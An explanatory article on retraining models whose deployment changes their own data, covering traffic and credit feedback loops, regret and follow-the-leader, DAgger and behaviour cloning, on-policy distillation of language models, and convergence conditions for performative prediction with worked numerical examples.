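# Repeated retraining on accumulated data when the deployed model changes the data

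## Why does using a model change the data it is later trained on?

Repeated retraining means refitting a predictive model on data collected while an earlier version was in use. Banks do this with credit scores, video sites with recommendations, and map services with travel times. A *round* is one cycle of deploying a model, collecting the resulting data and refitting. The deployed model often affects the world, so the model from one round helps produce the data for the next. If it had no effect, each round would add more data of the same kind and the fit would slowly improve.

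A traffic app can change the traffic it predicts. Google Maps chooses routes from current and historical traffic trends (*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, 2021) and uses a neural network to estimate travel times for users worldwide (*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps*, 2021). Suppose such a model, fitted to last month's speeds, predicts 12 minutes by a side road and 20 by the highway. Drivers take the side road, it fills up, and the trip takes 25 minutes. Their phones record that time, which goes into the data for the next fit. The 12-minute forecast matched the old data but failed because people acted on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call such forecasts self-negating. Others are self-fulfilling. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely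 to click it.

A Google experiment showed that routing advice changes traffic. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the study, in which a navigation app's routing alternated between its normal form and a modified one over six months in ten large US cities. On the modified days, the app steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city. Fewer than 2% of trips got a different recommendation, yet median speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and about 0.35% across all the segments that gained or lost traffic. These are small effects of a deliberately small change, and the study was about congestion, not retraining. But a travel-time model has to predict speed, so a model fitted on the modified days would have had slightly different data from one fitted on the normal days.

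Ordinary machine learning assumes that deploying a model does not change the data. An engineer fits a model on a training set, scores it on a separate test set, and trusts the score because training data, test data and future cases should all come from one fixed distribution $D$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on a data point $z$, the test score estimates the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,\ell(z;\theta)$, where $D$ does not depend on $\theta$. If deployment changes $D$, the score estimates the loss only on the distribution from before deployment. A difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it is used on is called *distribution shift*.

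Many shifts have nothing to do with the model. The change to winter is one, and refitting on winter data deals with it. A shift caused by deployment is harder to handle because deploying the refitted model can shift the data again. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the retrained model soon has the same problem and needs retraining again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him by showing that if the outcome responds continuously to the published forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication, although refitting may not find it. For the side road, that forecast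 might be 17 minutes, a figure that attracts just enough drivers to make the trip take 17 minutes.

### What deployment can change

A data point can be treated as a pair $(x, y)$, a situation and its outcome. Deployment can change which situations occur, which outcome follows from a given situation, and which pairs are recorded. These three categories are enough for studying retraining, though *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five feedback loops by the part of the decision process that a decision feeds back into.

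Deploying a model can change the situations in which it is later used. Pagan and colleagues note that home assistants have worked worse for non-native speakers. If those people stop using the product, the next round's recordings come from native speakers, and the refitted model may work even worse for the people who left. People can also stay and adapt, as when loan applicants change their payment patterns to suit a credit model. These effects may build up over many rounds, so that the data depends on earlier models as well as the current one. In the routing model of *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026), for example, a diversion that turns out slower than a driver's usual road can make drivers less willing to follow later advice.

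Using a model can change outcomes even when the situations it is applied to stay the same. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give those students extra help. Kehrenberg and colleagues use this as an example of a shift that the institution wants. But the better the help works, the less accurate the original forecasts appear, and a model naively refit to the new outcomes would wrongly rate these students as low-risk from the start.

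The last kind of change is in what gets recorded, and it can happen even if the world stays the same. A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, an employer learns about the skills only of those it hired, and a predictive policing system records crime only where officers patrol. The same can happen with some traffic apps, which base their advice on data from their own subscribers. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (2020) models this arrangement. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from several commercial services. The number of road segments that carried any vehicles was 4% to 14% lower when every driver followed the app than when nobody did, depending on the city and service. An app that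 relied on its users' phones would get no new speed data from the emptied roads. The simulation has no retraining step, so it covers only one pass around the loop.

Lending is a common example partly because it can show all of these changes at once, but the changes cause different problems. When situations or outcomes shift, the new data still correctly describe the world as the deployed model has changed it. Data are missing, however, when deployment determines what gets recorded, and repeating the same decisions doesn't fill the gaps.

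### Refitting on the newest data or on all of it

Someone who retrains has to decide what to do with the old data. *Latest-only retraining* fits each new model to the most recent round alone:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta),$$

where $D(\theta_t)$ is the distribution of data that deploying model $\theta_t$ brings about. The literature calls this repeated risk minimization. *Accumulated retraining* fits to every round so far:

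$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell(z_s;\theta), \qquad z_s \sim D(\theta_s).$$

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta_t$ fitted under squared loss, and each round yields one outcome $z_t$. Latest-only retraining predicts the last outcome, while accumulated retraining predicts the average of all past outcomes. From the second round on, the accumulated update is $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (z_t - \theta_t)/t$. The prediction moves by half of its latest error in round 2, and by one hundredth in round 100. Because these steps shrink, accumulated retraining resists disturbances but also adapts slowly when the world really has changed.

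A similar trade-off appears in traffic research. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) found that, in a traffic model, widespread use of routing apps can keep drivers switching between highways, so that congestion oscillates. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) reports that, in a different model, travel times averaged over a period prevent jams that outdated instantaneous readings would cause. In both cases drivers react to current information and no model is refitted, but averaging damps the overreaction in much the same way.

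### Online learning and regret

If the data depend on the model, it is not obvious what it means for retraining to work. Online learning offers one answer that assumes almost nothing about where the data come from. In each round, the learner commits to a model $\theta_t$, then receives a loss function $\ell_t$ and incurs the loss $\ell_t(\theta_t)$. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) introduces the setting as a number-guessing game against an adversary, who may pick the number after seeing the guess in order to make the guesser lose. A world that reacts to the deployed model is a mild case of such an adversary. Retraining fits this protocol if $\ell_t(\theta)$ is the loss $\ell(z_t;\theta)$, where $z_t$ is the data that resulted from deploying $\theta_t$.

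Against an adversary no learner can promise a small total loss, since the outcomes may be impossible to predict. What it can promise is a small *regret*, its total loss minus that of the best single model on the same data:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \max_{\theta}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(\theta)\bigr].$$

The maximum falls on the model with the lowest total loss, since that is the one the learner trails by most.

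A *no-regret algorithm* is a learner whose regret divided by the number of rounds $T$ goes to zero for any sequence of losses. The name is a little misleading, because total regret can grow forever, as long as it grows more slowly than $T$.

The most obvious learner is *follow-the-leader*, which in each round uses the model that would have done best on all the data so far. Farina and Perdomo (2026) observe in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that this is the same as accumulated retraining. Latest-only retraining is also called "retraining", but it is not follow-the-leader. Accumulated retraining matches follow-the-leader exactly only if each refit minimises the total past loss, which is easy for an average and much less certain for a large neural network.

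Suppose the outcomes are 1, 0, 1 and the loss is squared error. Follow-the-leader starts at 0.5 because it has no data yet, and then predicts the average of the outcomes so far.

| Round | Prediction | Outcome | Loss | Loss of always predicting 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | 0.67 |

The best fixed prediction in hindsight is 2/3, the average of the three outcomes. Its total loss is 0.67, so the regret is 1.5 − 0.67 = 0.83, or about 0.28 per round.

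Three rounds are too few to show the regret per round shrinking, but Orabona's proof shows why it must. The proof compares the real learner with a hypothetical one that refits just before each prediction with the coming outcome already in the data. The hypothetical learner's total loss is never higher than that of the best fixed prediction. Here it would predict 1, 0.5 and 2/3 and lose 0.36, against 0.67 for the best fixed prediction. The real learner's data lacks only the coming outcome, and one data point moves an average of $t$ numbers between 0 and 1 by at most $1/t$. The real learner's extra loss in round $t$ is therefore at most a constant times $1/t$, and over $T$ rounds those terms add up to roughly $\ln T$. Orabona's bound on the total regret is $4 + 4\ln T$ for any sequence of outcomes between 0 and 1. The bound is very loose for three rounds (8.4, against a true regret of 0.83),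 but after a thousand rounds it guarantees an average regret of at most about 0.03.

The argument needs the leader to settle down, which squared loss ensures. Huang, Lattimore and colleagues (2017), in *Following the Leader and Fast Rates in Linear Prediction*, describe follow-the-leader as known to do well when losses are convex and curved. Without curvature, it can fail. For example, when the outcomes alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and the loss is the absolute error $|\theta - z|$, the leader is 1 after an odd number of rounds. After an even number, every prediction between 0 and 1 is tied. If the learner then chooses 0.5, its predictions alternate between 0.5 and 1, and it loses 0.75 per round on average, while any fixed prediction between 0 and 1 loses 0.5. The average regret stays at 0.25 however many rounds are played. So accumulated retraining is a no-regret algorithm for some losses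 and not for others. Farina and Perdomo cite the standard sufficient condition. If every loss curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative $m$, and its slope never exceeds $G$, the regret of follow-the-leader after $T$ rounds is at most $\frac{G^2}{2m}(\ln T + 1)$.

Two parts of the definition of regret matter once the model influences its data. First, computing regret requires the loss that every other model would have had, so the learner must see the outcome no matter what it predicted. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi's foreword to Orabona's book gives the spam filter as a case where this requirement is not met, since users give feedback only on the emails that reach the inbox. Second, the definition compares models "on the same data". The constant prediction 2/3 is scored on the outcomes 1, 0, 1, which arrived while the learner was predicting something else. If someone had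 deployed 2/3 in every round, the outcomes might have been different. Another quantity, policy regret, allows for this.

### Terms and symbols

Notation varies between fields. For instance, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write $\gamma$ for the curvature of the loss, but in reinforcement learning $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The table gives each symbol one meaning and also defines the terms not yet defined.

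| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Policy | A rule that chooses actions, often the result of optimising against a fitted model |
| On-policy data | Data from rounds in which the policy or model in question was itself in use |
| Distribution map, $D(\theta)$ | The function from a deployed model to the data distribution it brings about |
| Sensitivity, $\varepsilon$ | How far the data distribution can move per unit change in the deployed model |
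| Curvature, $m$ | The strong-convexity constant of the loss |
| Smoothness, $L$ | A bound on how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the data |
| Discount factor, $\gamma$ | The weight on a reward one step later, relative to the same reward now |
| Performative risk | A model's expected loss on the data that its own deployment causes |
| Stable model, stable mixture | A model, or a random choice among models, that no other model beats on the data it causes |
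| Optimal model | A model with the lowest performative risk |
| Policy regret | The learner's total loss minus what a fixed choice would have lost on the data that choice itself would have caused |
| Coverage | How much of what a given policy would do and meet appears in the training data |
| Exploration distribution | A chosen source of situations and actions that the learner samples whatever the current policy would do |

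## How does collecting data from the current policy correct the mismatch?

The correction is easiest to see in imitation learning, where an expert, either a person or a program, demonstrates a task and a learner fits a policy that reproduces the expert's actions. The most basic method, *behaviour cloning*, is ordinary supervised learning. It records the situations the expert met and the action taken in each, then fits a model that predicts the action from the situation. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, count ALVINN among the earliest successes. ALVINN was a 1988 neural network with one hidden layer of five units that learned to steer from images and drove a vehicle across North America.

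### Why a copy of the expert drifts

In behaviour cloning, a model is trained on an expert's driving but must act in situations created by its own. Suppose the model steers slightly too far to the right and ends up near the edge of the road. The expert never drove there, so the data contain no example of steering back. The model's next action is little better than a guess, and a wrong guess takes it further from the situations in the data. Researchers call this *compounding error*.

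Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use a result Ross and Bagnell proved a year earlier to bound how bad the mismatch can get. Let $T$ be the number of steps in one run of the task, and let each step have a cost between 0 and 1. If the copy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $p$ of the situations the expert meets, its total expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2p$. One factor of $T$ counts the opportunities for a first mistake, and the other counts the steps that can go wrong afterwards. With $p = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100, so every step may go wrong. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number of mistakes would be 1.

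The bound is a worst case, but simple examples come fairly close to it. If each step has a 1% chance of a first mistake, and every step after that is also wrong, a run of 100 steps contains about 37 wrong steps on average. If the chance is 0.1%, the average is about 5 wrong steps in a run of 100 and about 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

### DAgger

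Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the situations it reaches.
2. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
3. Add the labelled situations to the pool from all earlier rounds.
4. Refit the policy on the whole pool.

In the usual version, the expert drives in the first round, when there is no policy yet. After that, the policy drives and the expert only labels. If the policy drifts to the edge of the road, the pool gains examples from there, each labeled with the correct way back. The expert can also take over at random for a shrinking share of the steps in later rounds. This helps when the early policies are so poor that they mostly visit situations a better policy would never reach.

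Refitting on the whole pool is accumulated retraining, so DAgger is a form of follow-the-leader. The proof treats each round of data collection as one round of online learning. Let $d_{\pi_i}$ be the distribution of situations that the policy from round $i$ reaches, and let $\ell(s,\pi)$ measure how far $\pi$ disagrees with the expert in situation $s$. The loss function for the round is then $\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\,\ell(s,\pi)$, and after $N$ rounds the definition of regret gives

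$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i)\;=\;\min_\pi \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi)\;+\;\frac{\text{Regret}_N}{N}.$$

The left side averages each policy's loss on the situations it reached. The first term on the right, $p_N$ for short, is the loss of the best single policy on the whole pool. At least one policy in the sequence does no worse than the average, so its loss on its own situations is at most $p_N + \text{Regret}_N/N$. The proof uses the no-regret property only here, so any other no-regret algorithm would work as well as follow-the-leader.

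A second argument turns this low loss into good performance. Imagine that the learned policy drives for the first few steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the total cost only if the two disagree at that step. The increase is then at most $u$, the *recovery cost*, which is the most that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Moving the handover all the way to the end takes $T$ such changes. Writing $J$ for the total expected cost of a run and $\pi^*$ for the expert, Ross and colleagues conclude that some policy $\hat\pi$ in the sequence satisfies

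$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,p_N + O(1)$$

after a number of rounds of order $uT$, up to logarithmic factors. The last term is a constant that does not grow with $T$. With $p_N = 0.01$, $T = 100$ and $u = 1$, the middle term is 1, where the bound for cloning was 100.

The theorem requires a loss that is bounded, strongly convex in the policy, and at least as large as the error from counting disagreements. The stated number of rounds assumes unlimited data in each round. With only a few runs per round, the proof requires on the order of $u^2T^2$ rounds. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the sequence, or to one picked at random. The last policy may be worse, so DAgger returns the policy that scores best on validation data.

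Even when these conditions hold, the bound can be weak. When one wrong action is fatal, as at a cliff edge, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows quadratically with $T$. If no policy in the class can match the expert across the pooled situations, $p_N$ stays large no matter how many rounds the learner runs.

### The driving, platform-game and handwriting experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. A human supplied the correct steering, and a linear controller learned to predict it from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Cloning did not improve with more laps of expert data, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that mixes many policies at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.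 With DAgger, which collected one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. DAgger's policy travelled 2,980 units on average, or 3,030 if the expert kept control for part of the early rounds, in stages that averaged about 4,200 to 4,300 units. Cloning did much worse because the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do when Mario was already pressed against one, and he often stayed stuck there. DAgger's data included those positions because its early policies got stuck in them too.

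The third test was handwriting recognition, on about 6,600 words. The model read each word from left to right and used its guess for the previous letter to help predict the next. A model that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the previous letter always correct raised this to 83.6%, and training with DAgger, on the model's own guesses, raised it to 85.5%. SEARN, a related method, did about as well as DAgger at a setting that keeps only the newest policy, although the same setting was unstable in Mario. Ross and colleagues point out that the model's earlier output is only a small part of its input in handwriting. Deployment therefore changes the data very little, which leaves a smaller mismatch to correct and makes instability less likely.

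### Why low regret gives a good policy here

Regret compares policies only on the same data. In most retraining loops that is a serious gap, but two features of imitation close it.

First, the expert can name the right action in any situation, including one that only a bad policy would reach. That action is the same whichever policy is running, so deployment changes only the inputs. One label is also enough to score every candidate policy on that situation. Unlike the spam filter, this learner therefore always has the full loss function needed to calculate regret.

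Second, a low loss on the situations a policy actually reaches means performance close to the expert's, provided that single mistakes are easy to recover from. The learner doesn't need to know how an untried policy would have performed. By contrast, a dynamics model fitted in the same way can predict the results of everything the current policy does and still be useless for finding a better one. DAgger's guarantee is also relative to the expert, so matching a mediocre expert perfectly still gives a mediocre policy.

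### Does plain imitation need correcting at all?

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was a main argument for interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, weakened that argument by showing that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if it uses the log loss, which is lower when the policy gives higher probability to the expert's actions.

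Suppose, for example, that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and is one of 1,000 candidate policies, each equally predictable. Log loss eliminates any candidate that contradicts the data even once. A candidate that departs from the expert at some point in at least 1% of runs has a chance of at most $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, of matching 1,000 demonstrated runs. The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most about 4%. If none does, the chosen policy departs from the expert in fewer than 1% of runs. Even if each of those runs incurs the full cost at all 100 steps, the expected extra cost is below 1, as in the DAgger example. The number of demonstrations this takes does not depend on the length of the task.

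The old bound still holds. It takes the error rate per step as given and assumes nothing about how training reached it, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the chance that a whole run contains an error. Their result requires that the learner can represent the expert exactly and that all steps share one set of parameters. If the expert acts randomly, the guarantee improves more slowly with data. They also proved that no interactive method can do better in general with the same number of demonstrated runs. In their experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, task length made little difference between 50 and 500 steps.

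The replies mostly drop one of these assumptions. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where the learner cannot represent the expert. Even if the class contains a policy whose runs closely resemble the expert's, cloning with log loss can return one whose error is larger by a factor of order $T$. They also proved that any objective that adds up losses step by step has this weakness in the worst case, including the objectives used in interactive imitation, so the result does not clearly favor DAgger. Their method that avoids the factor requires too much computation to be practical.

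DAgger may still do better than cloning on ordinary problems. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied learners that cannot observe everything relevant to the task, and varied the task length from 50 to 450 steps. Cloning's shortfall grew strongly with length, while DAgger's grew less. Together with the mild results of Foster and colleagues, this suggests that compounding error may arise mainly because the learner cannot express the expert's policy, rather than because data is scarce. For example, the Mario planner could see the game's internal state, but the learner could not.

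Continuous actions cause a different difficulty. A copied steering angle is always slightly off, so the probability that the copy never departs from the expert is zero, and counting the runs without a departure doesn't help. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system is stable. It also gives preliminary evidence that demonstrations covering a wide range of situations avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also recommends such exploratory demonstrations, along with policies that fix several actions in advance. Exponential growth is the worst case, though, and the walking robot on which Foster and colleagues saw little effect also has continuous actions.

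Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, kept the assumptions of Foster and colleagues but counted individual labels rather than whole runs, since an expert who labels a whole run labels $T$ situations. In their version of DAgger, the learner picks a single situation from the current policy's run, asks for one label, and updates at once. With $N$ labels, its total reward falls short of the expert's by at most about $uT\log|\Pi|/N$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. With the same labelling budget, the bound for cloning is about $RT\log|\Pi|/(CN)$, where $R$ is the largest total reward in a run and $C$ is the price of an interactive label relative to a demonstrated one. Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/u$, which means that mistakes are easy to repair and interactive labels are not too expensive. On simulated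 robots with runs of 1,000 steps, the interactive learner matched or beat cloning on several of four tasks with half as many labels, although the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

Li and Zhang also describe a task in which each method fails alone. The expert drives along a cliff edge, where a wrong action is fatal, and occasionally moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never visits. A cloned policy eventually ends up in the rest area and stays there, because no demonstration includes it. A purely interactive learner keeps falling off the cliff in its early rounds, so it learns little about the rest of the edge. Combining demonstrations of the edge with a few labels from the rest area solves the task. This is a good practical argument for starting from demonstrations and correcting afterwards, which is roughly what DAgger does when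 the expert drives the first round.

### Language models graded on their own text

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Fine-tuning a small "student" model on text generated by a stronger "teacher" is behaviour cloning. In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates the text and the teacher evaluates it. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the student generates an answer to a question. At every position in the answer, the teacher computes probabilities for the next token given the student's text so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The text so far corresponds to the situation, and the teacher corresponds to the expert.

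Unlike in DAgger, each answer comes from the current student, so there is no growing pool, and each update is a small step instead of a full refit. DAgger's theorem does not cover this procedure because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. Both methods simplify the problem by treating the visited situations as fixed during an update, even though changing the policy will change them.

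Grading every possible token at every position takes a lot of memory. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two versions that use less, one that grades only the token the student chose and one that grades the few tokens to which the student gave the highest probability. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (November 2026) uses the second version in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and final tuning. The student continues a passage for up to 512 tokens, and a frozen teacher grades the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, without anyone having to check whether the final answer is right. If there is no stronger teacher, the student can sometimes act as its own. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) covers methods in which a copy of the student grades the attempt using extra information, such as a worked demonstration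 or feedback on the answer.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that noise can make it important to collect data from the learner's own policy. Foster and colleagues' result, which would suggest that this is unnecessary at least when the student can represent the teacher, does not account for noise. In the noisy setting, a random action replaces the expert's with probability $\eta$ at each step, and the learner wants to match the expert without the noise. At 10% noise, only about one demonstration in 38,000 gets through 100 steps without a random action. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert about situations the learner itself reaches, the number of rounds grows only with the square of the length. That result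 assumes that the learner knows the noise level and the noise distribution, though a related algorithm handles unknown noise when the clean expert is deterministic.

Experiments by Sriraman and colleagues show that on-policy text alone is not enough. In one, a small model added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote out the intermediate sums. With an accurate teacher, plain fine-tuning learned fastest. They then gave the teacher a 20% chance of making its first error at each token, and everything after that error was noise. Fine-tuning and standard on-policy distillation both learned nothing, even after more than a million queries to the teacher. Their proposed variant, NAIL, in which the student always writes its most likely token instead of sampling one, reached perfect accuracy. A plausible reason is that a sampling student makes random errors and so keeps querying the teacher on text that already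 contains a mistake.

They also tried grade-school maths problems, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher that solved 59.89% of them and a 270-million-parameter student. Every on-policy method clearly beat fine-tuning, even with the normal teacher. That fits the view that cloning works worst when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. When the researchers made the teacher's sampling so random that its answers scored 0%, only one version of NAIL learned anything.

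The result also depends on how the loss compares the student with the teacher. Most on-policy distillation uses the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages over what the student writes. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that this heavily penalises text to which the teacher gives a low probability, but does little directly to teach the student teacher behaviours it never tries. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a student has several teachers, fine-tuning on their text leads towards the ordinary average of their probabilities, while reverse divergence leads towards a rescaled geometric average. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one teacher gives the right one a probability of 99% while another cannot tell which is right and gives it 50%. The ordinary average is about 75% and the geometric one about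 91%, so the geometric average preserves more of the confident teacher's knowledge. But if the second teacher is badly wrong and gives the right answer 0.01%, the ordinary average is still about 50%, while the geometric one falls to about 9%.

A more basic weakness is that DAgger relies on an expert who knows what to do in any situation. A language-model teacher may not, because a student's muddled, half-finished argument can lie far outside the teacher's own training distribution. Di and colleagues review several 2026 findings of this kind. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's guidance becomes less useful as the student's text gets longer, and that training becomes unstable first at late tokens and then at earlier ones. Wang and colleagues found mismatched pairs of models in which wrong answers received higher average grades than right ones. Fu and colleagues found that unreliable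 grades can reinforce repetitive or meaningless text. Some newer methods therefore stop the student before the grades become unreliable. Others let the teacher write part of the text, much as DAgger's expert can take control in the early rounds.

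## When does retraining settle down if people react to the model?

DAgger works because the expert's answer in a given situation stays the same whichever policy is running. A bank that refits a credit model has no such fixed answers to learn from, because applicants change their habits to suit the new model. When the bank refits, the applicants may change again, and it is not obvious that this ever stops.

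Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out conditions under which retraining settles down, in the paper that introduced *performative prediction*, the study of models that change the data they are supposed to predict. The set-up needs only a loss function and the distribution map $D(\theta)$. Retraining on only the latest data can settle only at a stable model, one that doesn't change when refit on the data it produces. It therefore settles if such a model exists and the refits reach it. A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk.

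### A condition for convergence

Let $G(\theta)$ be the model that comes out of refitting on $D(\theta)$. Take any two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and imagine deploying and refitting each of them. The proof shows that the two refitted models can be closer together than the originals were:

1. The two deployments cause similar data. By the definition of the sensitivity $\varepsilon$, the distributions $D(\theta)$ and $D(\theta')$ are at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$ apart. The proof measures this gap by the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
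2. Similar data give similar gradients. At $G(\theta')$, the average gradient of the loss over $D(\theta')$ is zero, since $G(\theta')$ minimises the loss there. Moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient by at most $L$. Over $D(\theta)$, the average gradient at the same place is therefore at most $L\varepsilon\|\theta-\theta'\|$.
3. A small gradient means that the minimum is close. If the loss has curvature of at least $m$, a gradient of size $g$ puts the minimum no more than $g/m$ away.

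Putting the steps together gives

$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon L}{m}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

If $\varepsilon L/m$ is below 1, each refit multiplies the distance between any two models by at most this factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that shrink distances, guarantees that a stable model exists. There can be only one, because refitting would leave the distance between two stable models unchanged instead of shrinking it. Setting $\theta'$ to the stable model shows that the current model's distance from it is also multiplied by at most $\varepsilon L/m$ in every round.

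Convergence is harder when people react strongly to the model (large $\varepsilon$) or the fit responds sharply to its data (large $L$), and curvature makes it easier. The bank has little control over $\varepsilon$, but it chooses the loss and can add curvature by penalizing large parameters. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that changing the units of the parameters doesn't help, because the three constants change together.

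Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, the loss is $(y-\theta)^2$, and the outcome after deployment is $y = 1 + 0.5\,\theta$. Refitting sets $\theta$ equal to the latest outcome. Starting from 0, the model becomes 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and approaches 2, which is stable because deploying 2 produces the outcome 2. Here $m = L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so the error halves each round and is below 0.01 after eight rounds.

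With feedback of −1.2 instead of 0.5, the model goes 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49, 1.59. A stable model still exists, at about 0.45, but each refit lands on the other side of it and 20% further away than the last. Feedback of +1.2 also fails to settle, because the model keeps increasing, from 0 to 1, 2.2 and 3.64.

Traffic forecasts have negative feedback, and retraining can settle if that feedback is mild enough. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a route where a longer forecast keeps drivers away. Suppose the trip usually takes 20 minutes, rain adds 12, and every minute of forecast above 20 takes half a minute off the real trip. On rainy days, a forecast of 32 minutes leads to a trip of 26. Refitting gives a forecast of 26, which leads to a trip of 29. Further refitting gives forecasts of 29, 27.5 and 28.25 minutes. The forecasts converge to 28 minutes, because a forecast of 28 leads to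 a trip of 28.

The theorem needs all of its conditions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining fails however weak the reaction is, because the loss has no curvature. Let the loss be $y\theta$, with $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome be $y = 0.01\,\theta$. Since the loss is a straight line in $\theta$, each refit moves $\theta$ to one end of the range, and the model alternates between 1 and −1 forever. If the data change abruptly at some value of $\theta$, there may be no stable model.

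### The credit-scoring simulations

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated bank. They fitted a logistic regression to predict default, using ten features for each of 18,357 people in a public credit dataset. Applicants could alter three of the features, which were the share of their credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of property loans. Each applicant wanted a lower predicted risk but faced a penalty that grew with the square of the change. The best response is to shift those features by $-\varepsilon\theta$, where a smaller penalty for the same change means a larger $\varepsilon$. The changes did not affect whether the person would default.

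For small $\varepsilon$, latest-only retraining converged within a few rounds, and for large $\varepsilon$ it diverged. In a version with only two features, a large $\varepsilon$ made the model oscillate. The theorem guaranteed convergence only for the smallest value tested, 0.01. A cheaper procedure that takes one gradient step per round also converged for small values of $\varepsilon$, although its stricter guarantee covered none of them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues later proved that gradient steps of a suitable size converge under the same condition as full refits. No weaker condition would guarantee convergence for the whole class of problems the theorem covers, but on a particular problem, retraining may still converge when people react much more strongly.

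The applicants' reactions came from a formula, as do the reactions in the other experiments in this literature. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no real-world dataset that records how data change under many different deployed models. Collecting one would be expensive and in some fields unethical. So anyone applying the theorem has to guess $\varepsilon$.

### People who react late

The theorem also assumes that people have finished reacting before the next refit. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, traffic probably reaches a new balance within hours, but loan applicants may take years to learn how a model treats them. Eight rounds could therefore take a few days for a traffic forecast and several decades for a credit model.

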